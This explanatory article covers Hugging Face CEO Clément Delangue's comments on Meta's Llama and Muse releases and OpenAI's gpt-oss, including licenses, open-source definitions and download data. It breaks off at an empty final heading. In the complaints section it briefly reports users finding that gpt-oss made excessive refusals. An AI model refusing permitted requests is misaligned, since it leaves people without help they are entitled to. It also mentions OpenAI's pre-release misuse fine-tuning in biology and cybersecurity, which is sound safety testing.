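# Clément Delangue on Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight releases

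## Who is Clément Delangue, and when is a released AI model open source?

Clément Delangue is a French entrepreneur and the chief executive of Hugging Face, which he founded in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. Most developers who release AI models to the public post them on the company's website, the Hugging Face Hub, where most users download them. Since 2023, some of the largest technology companies have also released models there. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama series of language models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Delangue has commented on these releases both as a campaigner for open AI models and as the head of a business that depends on them.

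In each case the company released the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run and adapt it. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. Whether it is also open source depends on the license and on what else the developer shares, and Meta and those who maintain the definition of open source have disagreed for years about what qualifies.

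### Hugging Face and its business

Hugging Face began with a chatbot app for teenagers. It changed course after its engineers published free code for running other people's language models, which grew into a software library called Transformers. When a developer types a model's name, the library downloads the weights from the Hub and loads them. That convenience largely explains why the big releases pass through the Hub. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* names a dozen hosts for Llama, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But a model missing from the Hub would also be missing from the tools developers already use and from the place where they post their modified versions. Built In reported that OpenAI offered both gpt-oss models on the Hub at launch. According to NVIDIA in September 2026, the Hub has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models.

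Downloads are free. The company earns its money from paid hosting, inference (running a model on a customer's behalf) and services to large firms, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Bet*. In March 2025 Delangue welcomed one of those firms, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, as a customer with almost 2,000 staff on the platform. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision*, put annualized revenue at roughly $150 million and noted that the company said it was nearing profitability.

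Delangue has a commercial interest in openness. Every model that a large company releases gives developers another reason to visit the Hub, and some of them end up paying to run what they find. But Hugging Face can host a model under Meta's conditions as well as one under a standard open-source license, and it can charge for running either. Its business therefore depends much more on the weights being downloadable than on the license terms.

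On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. That is about 86 times annual revenue, and nearly three times the $4.5 billion at which investors valued the company in 2023. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in the announcement that Delangue had come to him while considering the company's future. Huang promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every developer and that Nvidia would not require anyone to use its chips there. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia wants open models to do well because they give customers an alternative to the closed labs and keep more of the market tied to Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm will receive part of the price because they backed Hugging Face's last funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform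 Hugging Face* (2026).

The deal has not closed. In late October, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed two unnamed sources' account that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. Huang left his post on November 12. In response, Delangue restated his commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia : Hugging Face défend l’IA open source* (2026). Huang returned to work on December 1. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported Delangue as saying that the upheaval had not stopped the plan, which regulators must still clear. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention scheme.

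### The parts of a release

A developer can share a model in pieces, and each piece gives outsiders a different power.

The weights let outsiders run the model on their own machines without asking the developer or being watched by it. Meta confirms that it cannot see the prompts or outputs of a downloaded Llama unless users send them to Meta or publish them. Outsiders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. They cannot learn from the weights alone how the model was made. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that rates releases part by part, calls weights "the most inscrutable component".

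Most developers train a model in two stages, and they may release the result of either. The first, general stage produces the base model, and the second teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Outsiders who have the base model can do the second stage differently, or compare the two versions to see what the second stage changed. If they have only the finished model, they must start from one that already reflects the developer's choices.

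Code also comes in two kinds. Inference code runs a finished model. Training code shows how the developer prepared the data and trained the model, so that others can check or repeat the method. Companies guard the training data most closely. Researchers can search it for copyrighted books, personal information, or test questions that the model was trained on. Someone with the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power could rebuild the model from scratch.

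### The Open Source Initiative's tests

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, has maintained a definition of open source software since 1998. Two of its ten criteria matter most for AI models. A license must not discriminate against any person or group, and it must not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field (the OSI gives business and genetic research as examples). Neither rule makes an exception for good motives, so a license that excludes arms makers does not meet the definition. Nor does one that excludes a single large competitor.

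Those rules were written when source code was all there was to share. In October 2024 the OSI added a definition for AI systems. It requires developers to release the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system, all on terms that respect the same freedoms. As a compromise, developers need not release the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some veterans of the movement thought this too lenient, because nobody can fully study a model without its data. Meta, by contrast, objected that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that the older ones do not fit today's models.

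### Three releases put to the tests

Llama 2, Llama 4 and gpt-oss fall short in different places.

| | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 4 (April 2025) | gpt-oss (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Meta's own | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 |
| Open to every person and firm? | No | No | Yes |
| Open to every field of use? | No | No | Yes |
| Enough information about training data? | No | No | No |
| Base model released? | Yes | Yes | No |

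Under Section 2 of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), a company needs Meta's permission to use the model if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. That month was June 2023, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time, so a start-up that reached 700 million users a year later would not need to ask. The clause therefore covers a short, fixed list of very large companies, several of them Meta's direct competitors. It will affect hardly any developers, but it still singles out a group of users, and the first OSI test applies however small that group is.

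The other notable clause bars licensees from using Llama 2, or anything it produces, to improve any other large language model. Developers often have a strong model write practice questions and answers, then train a second model on them. With Llama 2, they could do this only for Llama 2 itself and its derivatives. The clause therefore rules out a field of use that would obviously interest Meta's rivals. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Fortune he thought Meta wanted some control over who used the model and for what. He called Llama 2 "not a fully open source system", though his view is not necessarily Delangue's.

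The OSI reached the same conclusion within days. Its director at the time, Stefano Maffulli, wrote in July 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source, citing the user threshold and Meta's list of forbidden uses.

Meta then dropped the ban on improving other models from its *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* of July 2024, but kept the 700 million threshold. It replaced the ban with a requirement to give credit. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of its name. This is a real concession, since it allows competitors a use that Meta had denied them, though they must advertise Meta's brand. Meta describes the earlier licenses as forbidding the training of any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the ban in the Llama 2 license covered only large language models.

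Most of the trouble with Llama 4 is in a separate document that the license obliges users to follow, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. In it, Meta withholds the rights to any multimodal model (one that takes in images as well as text) from people domiciled in the European Union and from companies with their principal place of business there. Both released Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the exclusion covers both. End users of a finished product are exempt. Under Meta's guidance, a company based in Paris may not build on Llama 4, but an American company may have its Paris office do so and may sell the product across Europe. Meta had already put a similar exclusion into the terms of Llama 3.2, and when Maffulli returned to the subject in February 2025, he counted that exclusion as one more reason why Llama was still not open source.

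The same policy bans whole fields of work, including military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta gives the example of an electric company in Burlington, which may not use Llama to help manage the grid. Such a rule fails the second OSI test whatever the reasons for it, though there may be good safety reasons.

Llama 4's training data is no better documented. Meta describes its sources as a mix of publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta a point for disclosing how it acquires data, which is fair, but nobody could rebuild a model from such a general description. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry adds that Meta documents nothing about the data for the second stage of training beyond an assurance of quality. It also records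 that Meta's public code only runs the model, though the license lists "training-enabling code" among the materials it covers. When asked whether Llama is open source, Meta answers that the models come under "a bespoke commercial license" and does not claim that they are open source.

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard license that the OSI approved long ago. The license has no user threshold, excluded region or rule about outputs, so a competitor of any size may use the models, change them and sell the result. gpt-oss therefore passes the older software tests, which every Llama model fails. But OpenAI said it would not release the training data, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models*, which linked the decision to the copyright lawsuits then pending against AI companies. Digital Watch's *OpenAI moves to challenge Meta and China with open-weight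 models* called the release "not fully open-source" because the training data was withheld, which is correct under the OSI's definition for AI systems.

OpenAI also didn't release the base models. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* marks base weights as available, but the index copies the entry for the finished model wherever a release doesn't distinguish between the two, and it names no separate base model for gpt-oss. The OSI mentions versions from earlier stages of training only as something a release may include, so the missing base models matter more to researchers than to whether gpt-oss meets the OSI's definition. Meta released more in this respect, publishing base models for both Llama 2 and Llama 4.

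The European Open Source AI Index lists some fuller releases, including OLMo from the American research institute Ai2, Apertus from a Swiss public initiative, and SmolLM from Hugging Face's own researchers. Delangue's company has therefore shared far more than weights, though its website depends on other companies that mostly share little beyond weights.

Delangue holds that the "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI", as quoted in HotHardware's *It's Official*. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that he argued on a press call about the deal that much of this power now lies with proprietary APIs, through which companies sell access to models they don't release. He wants to counter this with many open models that anyone can build on and compete with, and he presents even the sale of his company to Nvidia as a way to spread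 power more widely.

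## How did Delangue respond to Meta's Llama models and their licenses?

Delangue celebrated what developers built with Llama, but no public comment by him has surfaced on Meta's license terms or on several of the releases. Hugging Face and its staff published much more, though they did not all use "open source" in the same way.

### From LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta announced the first LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers and organizations it approved. Someone leaked them in early March. *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023) recounts that Meta sent takedown orders to sites including Delangue's Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, then gave up once copies had spread across the web. No comment by Delangue on the release or the leak has surfaced.

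On June 22, 2023, Delangue testified before the science committee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023) describes his company's mission as "to democratize good machine learning". According to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*, he told members that open science and open-source AI were "extremely aligned with the American values and interests". He also said that open work had powered recent progress in AI, and he named PyTorch, a programming library that researchers at Meta first developed and released under a standard open-source license. This gave Meta some credit, but for software it had released years earlier. His argument was about openness in general, so we can't tell from it what he thought of a model that Meta had tried to keep from the public.

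Llama 2 followed on July 18, 2023, and this time Meta allowed commercial use. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, signed a statement of support that Meta published with it. The signatories backed "an open innovation approach to AI", which could describe almost any license. Chaumond's signature does not establish Delangue's view of Llama 2, and no comment on it by Delangue himself has been found.

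Delangue's clearest response to any Llama model came after Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024. In a post on the Hub, he wrote that users had already shared almost 1,000 variations of the model publicly, and that companies were using many more privately. He said that "everyone should fine-tune their own models" to suit their language, industry and hardware, and asked whether there would be 10,000 variations by the end of the following week. The post has no exact date, but he probably wrote it in late April, since The Decoder's *Meta feels pretty good about the launch of Llama 3* reported more than 600 variations one week after launch.

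A tenfold rise in about a week was more of a rallying cry than a forecast. Each variation exists because someone outside Meta had the weights and did further work on them. Customers of a closed model can do such work only if the owner offers it, and on the owner's terms. Measured by the number of variations, Llama 3 was a success regardless of its license. Delangue did not mention the license, which still barred people from using Llama 3's outputs to improve other language models.

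A few weeks later Delangue wrote that he would choose Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and its best-known advocate of open releases, over Elon Musk "every single day of the week". Delangue was praising scientists who publish their research openly, but he did not mention Llama.

No comment from him on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has surfaced. That October, clem (2024) asked which company would be first to have the most liked model on Hugging Face: "StabilityAI, Meta, Black Forest or someone else?" StabilityAI and Black Forest make image generators. A line below the question, asking why OpenAI was missing, appears to be a reader's comment. All three companies he named had released prominent models under their own restrictive licenses, and he treated them all as contenders. He did not call any of them open source in the post.

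Llama 4 came out in April 2025 with the exclusion of European developers described earlier. No statement by Delangue on Llama 4 has surfaced, although he is French and founded a company that promotes open AI.

### Meta's reversals

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made his fullest case for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter released alongside Llama 3.1. He predicted that open models would overtake closed ones, as the free operating system Linux had overtaken closed versions of Unix once enough developers were improving it. He argued that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, as Meta had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. He called Llama open source throughout the letter, despite the user threshold in its license.

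By July 2025, Zuckerberg's tone had changed. In an essay on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. On April 8, 2026, Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open-source models in the future but gave no date. No reaction from Delangue has surfaced.

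The first of those models, Muse Glimmer, appeared on August 10, 2026. It is small enough to run on a good laptop, and Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 license. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. The license drew more comment than usual. Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed it as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quoted Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a British trade body for open technology, as saying that Glimmer had "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions". Brock added that the model was not fully open source, because Meta had kept back the training data and code.

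Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States should make its own open models the best in the world instead of restricting foreign ones. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quoted his phrase "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Delangue says something very similar about concentrated power, but no endorsement of the essay from him has surfaced. Hugging Face engineers published a long, enthusiastic guide to Glimmer that day, but not in his name.

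In August, Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. It released them on October 15, 2026, as Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and uses 42 billion of them at a time. It has about 27 times as many parameters as Glimmer. Meta suggests running it at home on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

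Meta did not say in its announcement which version of Muse Spark it had opened. It had also released version 1.3 by then, so some observers suspected that the open model was a newer one damaged by extra safety training. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it much more likely to be version 1.2 with additional safety training, which lowered its score by one point on a widely used index of model ability. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) supports his view. Meta kept its promise after two months, but outsiders did not get exactly the model Meta had been running.

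The model that Meta promised in August as its best was no longer its best when developers could download it, because Meta had announced a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, days before the release. Constantin (2026) reported this under the headline *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*.

Meta did not use Apache 2.0 this time. It wrote a new Muse Model License "with limited commercial terms". Lambert, who left Hugging Face some time after his 2023 comments on Llama 2 and now writes about open models independently, found in it nearly every restriction he had criticized in recent years:

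- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys the model needs a separate license from Meta if its whole business takes in more than $20 million a month.
- Users must accept a policy on permitted uses.
- These terms extend to the model's outputs and to any derivatives, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use it to generate training data for other models.

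The revenue limit affects many more companies than Llama's user threshold did. It is equivalent to $240 million a year, which plenty of businesses much smaller than Meta's competitors exceed. Hugging Face's revenue is below the limit, but the revenue of Nvidia, its prospective owner, is far above it.

By the autumn of 2026, Meta had released two Muse models within ten weeks, one under Apache 2.0 and a much larger one under its own restrictive terms. The releases gave Delangue a good opportunity to distinguish between open models by their licenses, if he makes such distinctions, but no comment by him on either model has surfaced.

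### Does he count Llama as open source?

Without a direct statement from Delangue, the best evidence is how he labels models in general. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in early August 2025, he called the models "open-source" in a post. Later that month, when Musk's AI company xAI released an older model, Grok 2.5, he posted about it as "open weights". Both companies had withheld their training data.

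Delangue's description of gpt-oss at least shows that he will call a model open source even if its training data isn't released, which is a looser standard than the OSI's definition for AI systems.

The contrast with Grok 2.5 is harder to interpret. Delangue called gpt-oss open source and Grok 2.5 open weights, while OpenAI had described gpt-oss as open-weight and Musk had described Grok 2.5 as open source. The licenses could explain the difference. OpenAI used Apache 2.0, while xAI wrote its own license and barred people from using Grok 2.5 to train other large models, much as Meta had with Llama 2. If Delangue reserves "open source" for models under standard licenses, he would consider Llama open weights and agree with the OSI's older software definition.

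But this is a lot to infer from two short posts, which he may have written without thinking about definitions. Some of his earlier posts also suggest otherwise. In April 2024 the models of a research group called WizardLM suddenly went private on the Hub. Delangue alerted users that this had happened to "all the open-source models and datasets" in the group's accounts. WizardLM had made several of its best-known models by fine-tuning LLaMA and Llama 2, and those models carried Meta's conditions. He was warning people that their demos would break, so he had little reason to sort the models by license. Still, someone strict about the term would probably have avoided it there. Around May 2024 he also joked in a reply on the Hub, apparently about OpenAI, that "they can open-source GPT4 now haha". He seems to have used the verb there simply to mean releasing a model.

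He may have become more careful between 2024 and 2025. But Turing Post, introducing an interview with him in 2026, used "open weights" and "open-source models" interchangeably when summarizing his views. The wording may be the interviewer's, and many people mix the two terms. Vaughan-Nichols called Llama 2 open source in 2023, and Nolan used both terms for Glimmer in the same article. Delangue's choice of one term over the other is therefore weak evidence of a considered view. He seems to use "open source" loosely, for most models that people can download and build on. That would probably include Llama, but none of the sources found quotes him calling it open source.

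Delangue's colleagues have been more explicit. Nathan Lambert said Llama 2 was not fully open source, but he also praised it. He told Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, that it was "a far more open release" than other leading language models of recent years and one of the year's biggest moments in AI. In *If it's not fully closed ML, it's open*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he called Llama 2 a victory for the open-source movement but "not technically open-source".

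Hugging Face's official posts have become less careful in their wording over time. *Welcome Llama 3* called the Llama models "open-access", a term that doesn't describe the license, and praised Meta's "commitment to open AI". *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (August 2026) opens with "Great news from the OGs of open source LLMs!", where "OGs" is slang for the originals. Glimmer had a standard open-source license, but Meta could only have earned that title with Llama, which never had such a license. The line is a friendly greeting to a major partner in a launch post rather than a judgment on Meta's licenses.

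Hugging Face has also tried a restrictive license. In July 2023, the month Llama 2 was released, it put custom terms on text-generation-inference, its software for running language models for many users at once. Willison quoted Chaumond's explanation that the company wanted to stop richer firms from hosting "an exact copy of our cloud services". Llama's critics saw a similar motive in Meta's user threshold. Chaumond said the experiment failed because it brought in no new licensing business and made outside contributions harder, as people were unsure of their legal position. The company returned to Apache 2.0 in 2024.

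This was software, not a model, and the account is Chaumond's. But Delangue ran the company throughout, so he presumably knows at first hand why a custom license puts developers off. Lambert similarly criticizes the Muse license as an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back. But he also writes that almost nobody obeys the rule about displaying a model's name, and that licenses have not so far determined which models people adopt, so the head of a model-hosting site might not worry much about them.

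Delangue may also have a business reason for saying little. In early 2024 he described Hugging Face as "the independent and agnostic platform for all AI builders". A company in that position has little to gain from disputing the label Meta, one of its largest suppliers, gives its models.

### Does the label matter?

Some of Hugging Face's own users think Llama should not be called open source. In a Hub discussion post, *If it isn't OSI-approved and subscribe to the OSD*, awaiken objected that companies were stretching the term to cover licenses that do not give users the right to use, study, modify and distribute the work. The user did not object to companies wanting to make money, but wrote that "we're doing the ecosystem a disservice" by calling something like Llama open source.

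The harm is practical because developers who see "open source" on software expect to be able to use it for any purpose without consulting a lawyer. With Llama they might be wrong, and find out only after building a product. The label also brings companies goodwill and sometimes legal advantages. Constantin points to the exemption for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act. If Meta can get these benefits while keeping its restrictions, it has less reason to drop them, and a company that accepts full open-source terms gets no extra credit.

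The best reply is that openness comes in degrees. Lambert used a scale by Irene Solaiman, who was then also at Hugging Face. It has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. He placed both LLaMA and Llama 2 at the fifth level, downloadable. Dividing models only into open source and everything else would put Llama 2 in the same category as GPT-4, whose weights nobody outside OpenAI could download. If the test were the OSI's definition for AI, gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer would also fail it. On this view, people who want companies to release more should give them credit for each step.

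That is a good reason to welcome Llama, as Delangue did when he counted its variations, but a poor reason to call it open source. Solaiman's scale works because each level has its own name. "Downloadable" or "open weights" describes Llama accurately while still crediting Meta for what it released. Using "open source" for the fifth level as well as the sixth hides the differences the scale is meant to show.

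## What did Delangue say about OpenAI's gpt-oss, and did events bear him out?

Delangue said much more about gpt-oss than about any single Llama model. He posted about it several times on August 5 and 6, 2025, and called it a comeback for OpenAI. The models did become some of the most downloaded of their size, but Delangue was an interested party because his company had helped OpenAI prepare the launch.

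### How OpenAI came round

Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Delangue is not known to have made any sustained criticism of this before 2025. The closest known example is his 2024 joke about open-sourcing GPT-4.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned through problems step by step at a much lower cost than its American rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, himself admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open-sourcing its technology. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, found commercial motives too. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, told her that some customers would never use ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. A bank may not let customer data leave its own machines, for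 example, and a manufacturer may want AI in factory equipment that has no internet connection. OpenAI had nothing to offer these customers. Rao also expected OpenAI to release something big, but not too big, to avoid competing with its own paid models.

Delangue says Altman told him at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that OpenAI was serious about open source, and asked what would be useful. OpenAI then collaborated quietly with Hugging Face for six months, according to Turing Post's guide to gpt-oss. Altman announced the plan publicly on March 31 and promised not to do anything "silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users, a dig at Meta's Llama license. He kept that promise by releasing gpt-oss under Apache 2.0.

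Hugging Face did a lot of the practical work. Its *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), which lists Delangue among its authors, credits dozens of staff, including the company's lawyers and commercial partnerships team. OpenAI's official demo site ran on Hugging Face's paid inference service, so Hugging Face stood to gain directly from the launch. Still, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names Hugging Face as one of 14 platforms OpenAI worked with before the launch, and does not mention the Paris conversation. Delangue's version may give Hugging Face a larger role than OpenAI would.

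### What he said that week

On LinkedIn, Delangue wrote, "Feels like a plot twist. Feels like a comeback," and added that it felt like the beginning of something big. He said gpt-oss had become the number one trending model out of almost two million on the Hub, and noted that developers already heavily used two older OpenAI releases, GPT-2 and the speech transcription model Whisper.

The reminder was fair. OpenAI's page on the Hub, in a snapshot that appears to date from about September 2025, shows roughly 11.5 million recent downloads for the two gpt-oss models combined and about 11.7 million for the eight listed versions of Whisper. So OpenAI was already a major supplier of open models, though not of models that competed with ChatGPT.

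### The two models

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of the larger one contains 128 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks four of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). As a result, the larger model uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, about 4 percent of its total, and the smaller uses 3.6 billion. This makes both models fast for their size.

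The models still take up a lot of memory, because the computer has to hold every expert in case the next token needs it. OpenAI reduced the amount by storing most of the weights at about 4.25 bits each, instead of the more common 16. The larger model would take up about 234 GB at 16 bits, but the compressed version fits on a single 80 GB data-center graphics card. The smaller one needs 16 GB of memory, which many home computers have. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* that he ran it on a Mac laptop using less than 12 GB.

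OpenAI said that gpt-oss-120b performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of its paid reasoning models, and that gpt-oss-20b performed about as well as the older o3-mini. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported 80.1 percent for the larger model and 81.4 percent for o4-mini. The results surprised Willison, who had not expected models this small to perform nearly this well.

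Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with Chinese open models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, soon ranked gpt-oss-120b as the most intelligent American open-weight model, but behind DeepSeek R1 and a model from Alibaba's Qwen series. Both of those are much larger, so OpenAI could reasonably claim the best performance for the computing power required, but not the best open model outright, though Altman said he believed it was "the best and most usable open model in the world".

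Before the release, OpenAI also trained versions of gpt-oss-120b for misuse in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. It reported that even these did not reach the "High" capability level in its safety framework.

### The complaints

The most damaging complaint was that the models knew very little. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, by the blogger thezvi, includes an early reaction from a user who pointed to the smaller model's published score of 6.7 percent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Models of similar size from Google and Mistral scored between 10 and 12 percent. The user added that nearly all the correct answers were about science and academic subjects, so the model knew even less about popular culture and everyday matters than the score suggested.

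Several people guessed that OpenAI had trained the models mostly on text generated by other models, which would reduce the risk of copyright claims and harmful content. OpenAI said only that the training data was mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

A model that can search the web does not need to memorize every fact, but it has to recognize when to search. Another user quoted by thezvi doubted that gpt-oss could do this, because language models tend to be confident even when they are wrong.

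Performance was also uneven. Will Schenk, who tested the smaller model for Turing Post, was impressed that it wrote good code on his four-year-old laptop, but it failed when it had to use tools to save that code to files. Other users complained of excessive refusals, and one found that the larger model kept putting equations into poems. Others were delighted, including a programmer who ran his own tests and found gpt-oss-120b clearly smarter than R1 and the Qwen models he tried. These were first impressions, mostly from people trying a handful of prompts, but reports of strong reasoning and weak knowledge were common enough to be believable.

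Researchers objected instead to the missing base models. Turing Post shared that complaint and also saw a commercial trap in Harmony, the format gpt-oss uses for its input and output. Harmony separates instructions, reasoning, tool use and final answers, much as OpenAI's paid Responses API does. Turing Post argued that developers who built around Harmony would find it easy to move to OpenAI's paid models later. OpenAI did encourage this, recommending its API to anyone who needed image input or built-in tools. But it published Harmony under an open-source license, and Hugging Face offered its own service compatible with the Responses API. Developers can therefore leave OpenAI as easily as they can join it, so "lock-in" seems too strong.

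OpenAI also gave up little by releasing the models. Willison multiplied the computing time OpenAI reported for training by market rental prices, and estimated that the larger model cost between $4.2 million and $23.1 million to train and the smaller at most $2.3 million. Those figures leave out the research behind the models, which Altman put at billions of dollars, but OpenAI gave away little of that research. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said OpenAI had built the models only from publicly known components. OpenAI also kept its best product closed, releasing the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model the same week.

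This matters for Delangue's case because he wants more than weights. In *The U.S. Will Be ‘Cooked’ in the AI Industry*, Zuhair reports Delangue's warning on X that American AI cannot become collaborative without "sharing science". By that standard, gpt-oss was a modest contribution. OpenAI gave up little by releasing the models, so it could do so without coming to share Delangue's view. That doesn't make the models any less useful to the people who run them.

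### Delangue's reply

About a day after the launch, Delangue responded on LinkedIn to the complaints about quality. He wrote that running new open models "isn't easy", especially with an unfamiliar format and so much demand. He said quality could suffer for a while because hosting companies were "racing against the clock with barely any sleep".

There is good evidence for this. OpenAI controls the whole setup when it runs a closed model, but every host of an open-weight model has to write or adapt its own software, and small mistakes can make the model look worse than it is. If the host formats the conversation incorrectly, the model receives input unlike its training data. If the limit on answer length is too low, the model may run out of room before it finishes reasoning. Willison ran into this second problem with his own software's default settings, and Hugging Face warned testers that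 too low a limit would lead them to mark the model down unfairly.

Håvard Ihle, who runs a benchmark called WeirdML, measured the effect of the host. gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5 percent through a service that chose a host automatically and 40.2 percent through a host called Fireworks. The smaller model rose from 30.0 to 35.9 percent, slightly above the larger model's score on the automatic setting. Anyone who tried gpt-oss that week without checking the host could easily have underestimated it.

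But a badly configured host can't explain the most serious complaint. The SimpleQA score came from OpenAI, which knew how to run its own model, and no later fix could add knowledge that the weights never contained or supply the missing base models. Delangue's reply explains some of the erratic results, and he presented it as an explanation of temporary problems rather than a full defense.

He later made a broader version of this point in a 2026 interview with Turing Post, saying that comparing open weights with a closed API was like comparing an engine with a car, because the API also includes tools and sometimes several models working together. This is a sensible warning about benchmarks, and also a good argument for companies like his, which sell the other parts of such a system.

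### What the rankings measure

gpt-oss did reach the number one trending rank that Delangue cited, but the rank measured attention over a short period. A widely anticipated release from the maker of ChatGPT was always likely to get there. The figure of almost two million models makes the achievement sound greater than it was, because only a small fraction of them had enough of an audience to compete seriously with gpt-oss. By July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's own research, 85.6 percent of models on the Hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads.

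Download counts are better evidence because they build up over months. On May 23, 2026, gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million downloads and gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, according to Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*. Each was first in its size class:

| Model | Size class (parameters) | Downloads | Runner-up's downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 to 50 billion | 68.3 million | 37.6 million |
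| gpt-oss-120b | 100 to 250 billion | 37.8 million | 6.1 million |

Both runners-up had been available for longer. Lambert and Brand also compared models at the same age, taking the tenth most downloaded model in each size class as a benchmark. gpt-oss-120b had about 19 times as many downloads as that benchmark a week after its release, and about 20 times as many after 180 days. The lead should have shrunk if people had merely been curious about OpenAI's return.

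This counts in Delangue's favor. In the first week, thezvi wrote that it was unclear what the models would be used for, apart from helping Chinese companies train their own. By the end of 2025, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* identified gpt-oss as the only newcomer of the previous six months to show early signs of changing the overall balance of downloads.

Download counts are an unreliable measure of how many people use a model, however. The Hub counts requests for a model's files, and many of these come from automated programs that repeatedly fetch the same model to test other software. Very few people own an 80 GB graphics card, so the 37.8 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b must include many repeats. The count can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and the Hub doesn't count people who get gpt-oss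 from another distributor, such as Ollama.

Lambert and Brand found that downloads generally follow the same trends as other measures of use, but the leaders can differ. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many hosts, records how much text each model processes. In January 2026, models from DeepSeek and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi accounted for 58 percent of OpenRouter's traffic among the leading open models. Downloads show that gpt-oss was popular with developers, but not how much they used it.

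### Gpt-oss in late 2026

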